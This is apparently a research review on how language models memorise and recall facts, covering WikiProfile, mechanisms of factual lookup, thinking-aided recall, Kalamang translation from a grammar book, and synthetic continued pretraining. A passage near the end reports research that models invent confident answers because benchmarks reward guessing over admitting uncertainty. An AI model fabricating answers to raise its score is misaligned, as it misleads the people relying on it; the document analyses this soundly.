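The High Court in London had ruled on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 4 November. According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, the judge reasoned that an "infringing copy" must at some time have contained or stored a copy of the work, and that this model never had. The court did not decide whether training on Getty Images' photographs was lawful. Getty had dropped that claim because, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* describes, it could not show that any of the copying took place in the UK. The judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026)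 still described the appeal as current on 23 November 2026. The disagreement is partly about law, but the evidence also differed, since GEMA could show a model reproducing the works in question. Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that whether a model has memorised a book must be established separately for each model and each book. They argue that this makes class actions, in which many authors sue together, a poor fit for claims about memorisation.

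### Reciting a book and knowing it

A high coverage score is evidence that a model has memorized the words of a book, but weaker evidence that it can answer questions about the book. The test only measures whether the model can continue the text after being given 50 tokens of it, whereas someone who asks how Harry gets his owl gives the model none of the author's wording. Allen-Zhu and Li's small model could predict the biographies it was trained on almost perfectly but failed most questions about them.

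A model can also learn a good deal about a book that it cannot reproduce word for word. Reviews, encyclopaedia articles and student essays describe plots and characters in many different words, and this kind of variety made facts recallable in the biography experiments. A model might learn from such pages who the hero of *Sandman Slim* is without retaining a sentence of the novel.

In 2023, Kent Chang, David Bamman and colleagues measured how well ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised books by asking them to fill in a name missing from a passage, where the rest of the passage did not give the name away. The models did much better on tasks such as estimating when a book first appeared if they had memorised the book. But the memorised books were mostly those with many passages on the web, and people also write more about such books, so the models may have learned the dates from that discussion rather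 than from the books themselves. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need pairs of books that people discuss equally often, with only one book in each pair memorised by the model.

Single facts are easier to test than novels because a researcher can check separately whether a model has encoded a fact and whether it can recall the fact.

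## Wikipedia facts that models hold but cannot recall

The rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model that cannot say which band played its first gig there may never have encoded the fact, or it may have encoded the fact but be unable to recall it, as happened with the biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's small models. An ordinary quiz does not distinguish between these failures, because both produce a wrong answer.

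In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to separate facts a model lacks from facts it holds but cannot recall. They studied 13 models from Google and OpenAI, the newest from late 2025. Their test, WikiProfile, asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. It uses only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose weights and training text are private.

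### One fact, ten questions

One of the facts concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of the group Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test encoding, the researchers give the model the start of the Wikipedia article, stopping just before Paterson's name, and have it complete the sentence. Chat models don't always continue a text in the expected way, so in a second version the researchers give the same passage and then ask for the bassist's name. The fact counts as encoded if the model passes either version.

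Four more questions, asked without the passage, test whether the model knows the fact. Two direct questions ask which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians, once in wording close to the article's and once in everyday language. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson and the three musicians formed, in the same two styles. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

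Each model answered every question eight times, and another model marked the answers. The grade for a question is:

grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Vague or missing answers do not count, and the model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. Suppose a model completes the passage with Paterson's name all eight times. It also names him in seven of its eight answers to one direct question and six of eight to the other, but it names the right band in only five of eight answers to one reverse question and three of eight to the other. Its grades on the four questions are 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.375. The last grade is below 0.5, so the model has encoded the fact but does not know it.

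Calderon and colleagues then repeated the questions with thinking turned on. They always tested encoding without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out the missing name from other facts.

### What the models recalled

The table divides the facts into four groups for five of the models. The rows add up to slightly less than 100 per cent because a few facts failed the encoding test but passed the knowledge test with thinking.

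| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not known, even with thinking | Known only with thinking | Known without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. Models trained to think recovered 40 to 65 per cent of such facts by thinking. GPT-5 had encoded but could not directly recall 33.7 per cent of all the facts, and thinking reduced this share by 21.5 percentage points.

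Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger mainly improves encoding and does not necessarily improve recall. Their figures for Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, support the claim about encoding but not the one about recall. The smallest model, with 1 billion weights, recalled about 6 per cent of its encoded facts without reasoning first, and the 27-billion-weight model recalled about 47 per cent. The larger model still had more facts that it could not recall, because it had encoded so many more.

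Rare facts were harder to recall even when the models had encoded them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the least-viewed facts and 99.5 per cent of the most-viewed ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the least-viewed facts it had encoded and 84.6 per cent of the most-viewed ones. Some of the failures on rare facts that Kandpal and colleagues found may therefore have been failures of recall.

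Reverse questions were also harder for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74 per cent. This disadvantage disappeared in multiple choice, where nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones and the other four did about equally well on both.

Calderon and colleagues take the multiple-choice results to mean that the models had learned the connection in both directions but failed to recall it in one. Another explanation is that once "Love and Money" appears among the options, the model can use what it learned in the forward direction to check whether that band goes with Bobby Paterson. It does not need a separate connection from Paterson to the band. The results are therefore compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' evidence that models store the two directions as separate entries.

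### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model can pass the encoding test with one success in two attempts, but it needs four successes in four to pass the knowledge test. This alone would produce a gap. Imagine a model that has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the six questions, independently of the others:

- chance of counting as encoded: 1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent
- chance of counting as known: 0.9⁴ = 66 per cent

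In this calculation, the model is equally good at every question, yet a third of its facts appear to be encoded but not known. The calculation exaggerates the effect, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others. Still, part of the gap in the real results must arise because a fact counts as encoded after any one success but counts as known only if the model succeeds every time.

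The same problem affects the comparison between rare and popular facts. If a model had a 77 per cent chance of passing each question about a rare fact and a 93 per cent chance for a popular one, it would count as having encoded 94.7 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones, almost exactly Gemini 3 Pro's figures. But it would count as knowing only 35 per cent of the rare facts and 75 per cent of the popular ones. Rare facts being somewhat harder in general could therefore explain both the small difference in encoding and the large one in recall.

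Calderon and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they varied the pass mark, but the two rules still differ. Their comparisons of direct with reverse questions, and of answers with and without thinking, are stronger evidence because each applies the same rule to both sides. The encoding test has the same answer as the direct questions, so looking only at encoded facts might favour direct questions. However, reverse questions were still harder when the researchers included the facts that had failed the encoding test.

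The encoding test may also be too easy because the passage, which has a median length of 100 words, could narrow down the answer enough for a model to guess it. The researchers rejected facts that looked guessable, but they used Gemini 2.5 Pro for most of this filtering, and it also wrote the questions and marked the answers. When GPT-5 marked a sample of 4,160 answers, it agreed with Gemini on 98.2 per cent of them.

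A figure of 95 to 98 per cent is also weak evidence of how much of their other training text the models have encoded. Developers probably give Wikipedia a prominent place in pretraining, and even its least-viewed pages cover subjects that somebody thought worth an article. A fact that appears once in a local newspaper is more like the invented passages that appeared only once in OLMo's training. Calderon and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for other kinds of text.

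### How a model looks up a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced what happens inside a model when it completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They examined two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), on about 1,200 sentences each.

A model represents every token in its context as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and updates the vector in each of its layers:

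new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

The attention update brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) update works on one token's vector at a time. Geva and colleagues switched off particular updates, measured how the prediction changed, and found three steps.

First, the early layers add information about the subject to the vector of its last token, here "Music". To read this vector, the researchers converted it into token probabilities, as if it had come from the last layer. For "Iron Man", the most probable tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". At the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early MLP updates reduced that share by about 88 per cent, and switching off the attention updates reduced it by less than 30 per cent,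 so most of this information came from the weights of the early MLPs.

Next, information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last position in the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. Blocking this movement reduced the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 per cent.

In the later layers, the last position then uses the relation to select the right attribute from the subject's vector, mostly through attention updates. Blocking its access to the subject at this stage reduced the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. Before the selection, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's vector favoured, and the attention update moved it to first place. Geva and colleagues saw attention updates select the answer in about 70 per cent of GPT-2's predictions, so the model must have reached some answers in other ways.

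The sequence suggests why recall could depend on how someone asks a question, although Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers and did not test this. A model asked where Oasis played its first gig gathers information about Oasis, which may include the Boardwalk. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the model gathers information about the club instead. If training linked the club's name to Manchester and live music but not to Oasis, the later layers cannot extract the answer, even though the weights contain the fact under the band's name. The long passage in the encoding test avoids this problem by supplying the original subject and many related details.

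On this account, changing the subject should matter more than changing the surrounding words. Calderon and colleagues' results fit this, since reversing the question made it harder but putting it in everyday language had no significant effect on the success rate. The test of everyday language compared only two wordings, both naming the same subject. A model could also have recalled different facts under each wording and still had the same success rate.

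*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important for storing facts in GPT-type models, but reports that models based on Qwen rely more on attention. Geva and colleagues' sequence is therefore well supported for two small models but only plausible for GPT-5 or Gemini 3.

### Why thinking helps

Thinking has an obvious use in questions that take several steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why it also helps with questions that take only one, such as where Oasis first played. They used models whose thinking can be turned on or off, so that the weights were the same in both conditions.

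They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and counted how often at least one was right. Thinking raised this figure for all three models, and in some cases nearly doubled it. It therefore let the models reach answers they would hardly ever have produced otherwise. Thinking did not help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, though there were too few multi-step questions for a precise comparison.

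Part of the benefit of thinking came from the extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on a set of simpler ones. A single copy of the sentence helped less. Each additional token gives the model another pass through its layers before it has to answer, which it can apparently use even when the words are meaningless. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of the repeated sentence peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and it never matched that of real thinking.

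Most of the remaining benefit came from the content of the thinking. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had written while thinking and removed any that gave away the answer. They then turned thinking off and put this short list of facts in the context, which restored most of the benefit. For example, a model trying to recall Oasis's first venue might write about the band's early days in Manchester, and those words could make "the Boardwalk" more probable. Going by Geva and colleagues' account, the new text may give the later layers more subjects from which to extract the answer.

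This method can also lead to wrong answers, because the facts the model writes may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of thinking. Answers were substantially more likely to be wrong when the thinking contained invented facts, and selecting answers whose thinking contained no invented facts improved accuracy.

In Calderon and colleagues' experiment, thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points when the facts were rare and 11.3 when they were popular. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2.

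Thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the models had encoded, but under 20 per cent of those they had not. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it already holds. That is probably right, but the comparison favours encoded facts. A model that fails one out of four questions about a fact needs only a small improvement to pass, and such facts are likely to be encoded.

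A model's ability to recall facts by thinking seems to depend on its training. Calderon and colleagues told the larger Gemma 3 models, which were not specially trained to think, to reason step by step. The models then got at least one of eight answers right more often, but their answers became less consistent. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even models trained to reason do not, by default, recall facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall.

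### Recognising a fact before being able to state it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked the difference between recognising a fact and producing it as models were trained. They fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, with ten paraphrases of each. One fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. After each pass through the text, they asked the models to name the cure, and separately to judge whether a proposed cure was right.

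All the models learned to judge the answers before they could produce them, and the training loss did not show when this happened. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly. This supports Palit and colleagues' finding that a model can fail to recall a fact it still holds.

When a fact about a cure was replaced with a new version, the models gave the new cure when asked for the cure, but accepted both the old and the new one when asked about each separately. The new text did not include a statement that the old answer was wrong. Ordinary text often leaves out the same information when facts change. For example, a page that names a new prime minister may not mention that the previous one has left office.

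Davidson and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models on real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50 per cent of the time, accepted the right score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. If two people disagreed about a score and one was right, the model would accept only the right score in about 70 per cent of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in about 2 per cent. The yes-or-no results are not directly comparable with the 50 per cent, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no basketball scores.

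More reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how often these models answered correctly. Calderon and Gekhman did find benefits, but they compared models with thinking on and off, whereas Davidson and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned. A small amount of reasoning may provide most of the benefit. It may also be harder to generate related facts that help a model recall a share price than ones that help it recall a club's name.

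### Why a model invents an answer

When the models in the WikiProfile test failed to recall a fact, they usually answered anyway. Fewer than 5 per cent of all responses were vague, incomplete or missing. The instructions probably encouraged them to answer by asking for only a short answer, but models also invent answers without such instructions.

Pretraining encourages models to guess names they cannot recall. In ordinary text, a name nearly always follows the phrase "The first band to play at the Boardwalk was", so a model that cannot recall the right name gives most of its probability to the names of likely bands. Whichever one it writes looks the same as a recalled fact.

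Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know, but the usual tests discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can raise the score but cannot lower it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and has a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 700 if it admits ignorance and about 730 if it guesses, but guessing also produces about 270 wrong answers.

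A penalty changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs one point, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Guessing then raises the expected score only when p is above 0.5, and the same model would lose about 240 points by guessing on the 300 questions. Davidson and colleagues note that most benchmarks still give a model no credit for declining to answer.

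Models can learn to decline to answer, at least in some situations. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model that Davidson and colleagues tested, refused most requests to produce the less widely reported facts, on which its accuracy was close to zero. Davidson and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained it to do so. The model was less likely to decline when asked whether a proposed answer was right.

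Fine-tuning a model on facts it has not encoded can make it invent answers more often. In a 2024 experiment, Gekhman and others found that a model learned examples containing such facts more slowly than examples consistent with facts it had already encoded. As it learned the new facts, it also gave more wrong answers about facts from pretraining. One possible reason is that these examples train the model to answer confidently when nothing in its weights supports the answer. Palit and colleagues' experiment suggests another reason, which is that learning new answers can temporarily keep a model from recalling old ones.

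A developer can avoid relying on recall by putting the relevant document in the context. The model still has to use the document correctly, which is much harder with a grammar of an unfamiliar language than with a page that names the venue of a gig.

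## A grammar book for a language the model has never seen

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The linguist Eline Visser wrote a 500-page grammar of it. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used her work to build a test called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model gets the reference material in its context and has to translate between Kalamang and English. The model could have learned very little Kalamang in training, so it has to rely on that material to translate well.

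Besides the grammar, the material includes a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, according to *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the test to study compact ways of storing long documents. *SIEVE* (2026) also uses the test but leaves out sample questions, because the test would lose its value if its questions appeared in training text.

### Scores against a human learner

Tanzer and colleagues scored the translations with chrF, which compares sequences of one to six characters in the model's translation with those in a reference translation. P is the share of the model's sequences that also occur in the reference. R is the share of the reference's sequences that the model produced. The usual version of the score gives more weight to R:

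chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

Suppose the reference is "fishes" and the model writes "fish". If we count only three-character sequences, the model's word has two ("fis" and "ish"), and both are among the four in the reference. P is then 1, R is 0.5, and the score is 56, whereas a comparison of whole words would give zero.

The best model of 2023 scored 45.8 when translating from English into Kalamang. The whole book did not fit in its context, so Tanzer and colleagues selected parts of it. A linguist who worked from the same material scored 57.0. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts a million tokens, could take in the entire grammar and scored 59.1. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives all three figures. The model scores are now dated, since Google and its competitors have replaced these models several times.

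The two-point lead over the linguist is also less impressive than it sounds. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that the test had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy. The linguist may also have picked up some Kalamang from the test sentences while translating them. Aycock and colleagues mainly object that nobody had checked which parts of the book the model was using.

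### Explanations and examples

A grammar book explains rules in prose and illustrates them with example sentences. Visser's has more than 1,000, each with a translation and a gloss that labels the parts of every word. In a sentence about a dog eating a fish, for instance, the gloss shows that the word for "fish" has an object marker.

Aycock and colleagues split the book into examples and explanations, and gave one or the other to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than 1.5 Pro. They combined the two sets of test sentences into one set of 100 and used chrF++, a version of the score that also counts matching words and pairs of words. So their scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

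| Material in the context | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 29,000 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,000 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

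The model translated into English as well with the examples alone as with the whole book, although the examples make up less than a fifth of it. When it translated into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book. But when Aycock and colleagues laid out the same examples more cleanly, with their glosses, the score with examples alone rose to 33.7, only 0.7 points below the score with the whole book.

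The remaining advantage may come from vocabulary. The explanations contain Kalamang words, and a model can use a word from a discussion of verb endings without following the discussion. Aycock and colleagues could predict the score for each kind of prompt fairly well from the share of the test's words that appeared in it. This doesn't rule out some help from the rules, because prompts with more Kalamang words often contain more grammar too. Still, one of the best prompts for translating into Kalamang was also among the shortest, at about 800 words. It supplied the five example sentences with the closest matching words for each word to be translated, and scored 38.9.

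The model may have failed to use the rules partly because it had to answer before it could work through them. Aycock and colleagues instructed it to put the translation on the first line of its answer, and they ignored anything after that. Someone translating from a grammar would look up the verb, find the right ending, and check the word order before writing the sentence. The prompts in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) allow this. They include similar words and sentences, a relevant passage of grammar, and an instruction to reason step by step about the language before translating. Aycock and colleagues' results are good evidence that a 2024 model got little from the explanations when it answered immediately, but weaker evidence about a current model that reasons first.

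Aycock and colleagues also tried two tasks that should depend more directly on knowledge of grammar. In one, the model had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a version with its words in the wrong order. In the other, it had to write glosses. The book's explanations did not help here either. In the glossing task, the model labelled 21.0 per cent of word parts correctly with the explanations alone, compared with 40.1 per cent with the whole book and 45.4 per cent with the examples.

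Grammatical information did help in another form. Linguists have condensed the grammars of many languages into a database of standard features, such as whether the verb comes before its object. Adding these features to the examples gave the best results on both tasks, though the gain in glossing was tiny, from 45.4 to 46.1 per cent on a test of 97 sentences. In judging word order, the features raised scores by up to 3 percentage points.

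### Other languages

The same pattern appears in languages the models had already seen. When translating from English into Guarani, a South American language, Gemini scored 26.6 with no material, 25.8 with the examples from a grammar book, and 22.2 with the whole book. Shaw and colleagues describe a study of 16 languages by Hus and Anastasopoulos in which GPT-4 Turbo did better with a dictionary and example sentences than with the full grammar in all but three cases. *Speaking of Language* (2026), an overview of this research, calls some of the study's translations into English, including those from Kalamang, "almost usable".

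Shaw and colleagues thought explanations might matter more when the sentences to translate are unlike the book's examples. They tested this with Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in and around north-eastern Nigeria but little text online. They scanned a 373-page grammar that had never been digitised, so the models could not have trained on it. Native speakers translated 1,000 sentences built around ordinary dictionary words and another 1,000 about health and humanitarian aid, a subject the grammar hardly covers.

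Sentence pairs were again the most useful material. The grammar alone was better than no material, but it was not enough for the specialised sentences. Automatic scores can penalise a correct translation for using different words, so Shaw and colleagues also had native speakers judge whether the models' Kanuri sounded natural. These speakers translated it back into English as well, so that an English speaker could compare its meaning with the original. The models were better at conveying meaning than at writing grammatical Kanuri.

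### Reading examples and training on them

A developer could train a model on the Kalamang examples instead of putting them in its context. Aycock and colleagues did this with NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights. After about an hour of fine-tuning on one graphics processor, it scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its context. It did worse translating into English, at 28.6. Fine-tuning Gemini on the same examples worked less well than putting them in its context or training NLLB on them, perhaps because Google had already trained Gemini heavily to follow instructions.

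Sentence pairs demonstrate the task in the test. Most documents state facts instead, and a reader may need to use those facts in ways the document never shows. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared how well a model does this when the facts are in its context and when it has trained on them. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash throughout and invented the facts so that the model could not already know them.

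One set of facts was about the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' work on the reversal curse. The model had to pick the right name from four, given a description that had always come after the name in the training documents. It was almost always right when all of those documents were in its context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them, although guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

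A score that far below chance means the model was favouring wrong answers rather than guessing. Some celebrities' names appeared both before and after their descriptions in the training text, so the model had learned to write those names after a description. When it had to name one of the other celebrities, it gave one of those names regardless of the description. Fine-tuning had therefore taught it both the facts and a preference for certain answers, much like the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found in their network.

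Another set tested simple logic. For example, given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model had to choose from six statements about how troff and yomp are related, including "All troff are yomp". Fine-tuning on such text raised accuracy above chance, but putting the text in the context worked much better. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that some of the fine-tuned model's correct answers came from word association. A model that links troff to glon and glon to yomp may favour "All troff are yomp" without following the logic, and the same associations give wrong answers for most other forms of argument.

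The most realistic set was a small encyclopedia about 110 kinds of animals and objects. It kept the structure of real knowledge but replaced the words, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". If gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, then gruds are rony. Putting the text in context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning here. Fine-tuning alone gave some success even on reversed facts, probably because the other articles provided indirect evidence. For example, learning that eagles have wings could help a model identify them as birds, even if it has only read that birds include eagles. Neither method did well when the text gave only the larger group that a kind of animal belonged to.

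Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, and their comparison may understate the benefit of having the text in the context. For the largest sets of documents, they put just an eighth of the text in the context because too much text seemed to confuse the model, so the benefit might be larger with a model that handles long documents better. The nonsense words may also have made the text harder to read than ordinary words would have.

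### Writing out the inferences

If a model can draw an inference from text in its context but not from text it trained on, a developer can put the text in context, have the model write out the inferences, and then train it on them. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence separately. They also gave it all the training documents and asked what followed from one document in light of the others. They added the results to the training text and fine-tuned the model again.

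This closed most of the gap. On several of the tests, the newly trained model did better than one with the original documents in its context. Everything the model wrote followed from those documents, so it added no new information to the training text. But the documents had only implied the reversed facts, and now the model could train on sentences that stated them.

The success on reversals comes partly from the instructions for rewriting single sentences, which included examples of reversals. A developer who already knows which inferences users will need can have a model write them out, but this is harder when nobody has foreseen how a document will be used.

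*Latent learning* (2025), a later paper by Lampinen and others, offers an explanation for why this case is hard. The name comes from experiments on rats by Hugh Blodgett in 1929 and later by Edward Tolman. Rats that had wandered through a maze without reward found their way quickly once there was food in it, because they had learned its layout before they had any use for it. By contrast, a language model's knowledge from a text may be tied to the text's form.

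*Latent learning* suggests that animals solve this problem with episodic memory, the memory of particular events. On one long-standing theory, the hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly while the neocortex learns general patterns slowly. An animal with a new goal can then recall an old experience and use it in a way that it did not need at the time. The equivalent for a language model would be to bring the original document back into its context. A model trained on a page that names Tom Cruise's mother may be unable to say who her son is, but a search for her name would find that page, and the model could read the answer from it.

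This is an argument for retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant ones in the context. But retrieval depends on the search finding the right document. A question about a mother's famous son contains a name to search for, but the search may miss a document that has no obvious connection to the question. A model that has the document's contents in its weights doesn't have to find it first.

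### Turning a small library into a large one

Developers often want a model to know a small collection of documents, such as a company's manuals. Simply continuing pretraining on them tends to fail. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. The model did worse after this training than before on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the texts.

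Yang and colleagues then expanded the collection with a method called EntiGraph. GPT-4 Turbo lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then uses the document to write a new text about how the items in each pair and each group of three are related. A document with 30 such items has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so even a short article can yield a lot of text with little repetition. They generated 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as the original collection had.

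| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model, without the documents | 39.49% |
| Trained on the EntiGraph text, without the documents | 56.22% |
| Original model with retrieval | 60.35% |
| Trained on the EntiGraph text, with retrieval | 62.60% |

Training therefore gave the model about 80 per cent of the improvement that retrieval did, and combining the two worked best. Paraphrasing the documents helped much less, which only partly fits the biography experiments. In those experiments, varying the wording and order was enough for the model to recall a fact, but questions about a whole article often require connecting several facts.

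Yang and colleagues explain the improvement with a simplified model of knowledge as a network of connections. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, training on the passages teaches only those two connections. A synthetic text about A and C spells out the third. The share of all possible connections that the model has learned after t synthetic texts is roughly:

share = p + C × [1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

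Here p is the share stated in the original documents, and C is the further share that can be inferred from them. The inferable connections fall into groups. Group k makes up a fraction μₖ of them, and each text has a probability aₖ of stating any given connection in that group. A connection has a 63 per cent chance of appearing within 100 texts if aₖ is 1 per cent, but only a 1 per cent chance if aₖ is 0.01 per cent. The model therefore learns quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and its accuracy never exceeds p + C, because rewriting the documents cannot reveal anything they do not imply. A curve of this shape fitted the measured accuracy closely.

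The small model's gains can't come entirely from GPT-4's prior knowledge, because GPT-4 answered only 51.30 per cent of the questions correctly without the documents. But GPT-4 had the documents in its context when it wrote the new texts, so some of the benefit came from its greater ability to interpret them. The score of 56 per cent looks close to what retrieval can achieve only because Llama 3 8B gained so little from having the documents in its context. GPT-4 scored 86.09 per cent with the right document in its context.

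In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model generate its own training material from documents. For each document, the model first proposed ways to learn the contents, such as putting events on a timeline, making up an analogy or testing itself with questions, and then carried out each one. The researchers trained the model on the resulting texts and tested it on 3,449 difficult SimpleQA questions whose answers are on Wikipedia.

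| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model, without the articles | 7.42% |
| Trained on repeated copies of the articles | 15.92% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 25.74% |
| Trained on generated questions and answers | 47.87% |
| Trained with Active Reading | 66.25% |
| Original model with the right article in its context | 65.85% |

Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words for each expanded version. The articles made up about 0.1 per cent of Wikipedia, so this comes to several hundred thousand words per article. The model that scored 66.25 per cent had been told what kind of quiz it would be given. Without that information, it scored 63.33 per cent. The 8-billion-weight model wrote its own study material, so the result did not depend on a stronger model. Text from a model with 70 billion weights led to a slightly lower score.

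The near tie with the open-book result has the same weakness as the one in the EntiGraph experiment. A Llama model with 70 billion weights answered 90.55 per cent of the questions when it had the right article in its context. On a test about companies' financial reports, where many questions require calculation or reasoning, Active Reading scored 26.83 per cent, while the original small model scored 44.36 per cent with the right document in its context.

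Recall of the original articles also dropped sharply when Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many other articles to the training set. It recovered when they raised the learning rate and mixed in much more ordinary pretraining text, though they could not say why the ordinary text helped. They then applied the method to all six million articles, producing a trillion tokens, or about 170,000 per article. The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5 per cent on the full SimpleQA test, up from 7.3 per cent. Llama 3.1 405B, a model 50 times its size, scored 17.1 per cent.

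Expanding a document also multiplies any mistakes in it. In *Autolearn*, Choi (2026) had a 14-billion-weight Qwen model write questions and answers about unfamiliar passages, check them against what it had already learned, and train on those that passed. Fourteen of 20 passages about real discoveries passed every check, but so did 13 of 19 plausible falsehoods. The experiment was small, and the model clearly improved on only five of 21 questions about the real discoveries and got worse on three.

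### What it costs to avoid looking things up

Retrieval needs little preparation. A program indexes the documents once, and replacing a document changes what the model reads the next time someone asks. In Yang and colleagues' system, the search found the right article for 99.63 per cent of the questions. But the model has to process the retrieved text for each question before it answers. Lin and colleagues add that retrieval takes extra storage and memory, and makes the answer slower.

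Training instead takes a lot of computation at the start but allows shorter prompts afterwards. Yang and colleagues trained twice on their 455 million tokens, for a total of 910 million. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so this is equivalent to reading about 2.7 billion tokens. Their articles averaged 5,000 tokens. If the model would otherwise read one whole article for every question, training would save computation only after about 550,000 questions. This estimate leaves out the computation GPT-4 Turbo used to write the synthetic text, and the training on old text mixed in to limit forgetting. WikiExpert's training used 8 trillion tokens, more than half as many as Llama 3.1's original pretraining.

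For a small collection that changes often, retrieval is therefore cheaper and, so far, more accurate. Training makes more sense when many people ask about the same documents, or when a question draws on so many documents that no search would find them all. Neither experiment tested whether the model could do what a document describes, such as follow a manual or a recipe.

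## Programs described in training but never demonstrated

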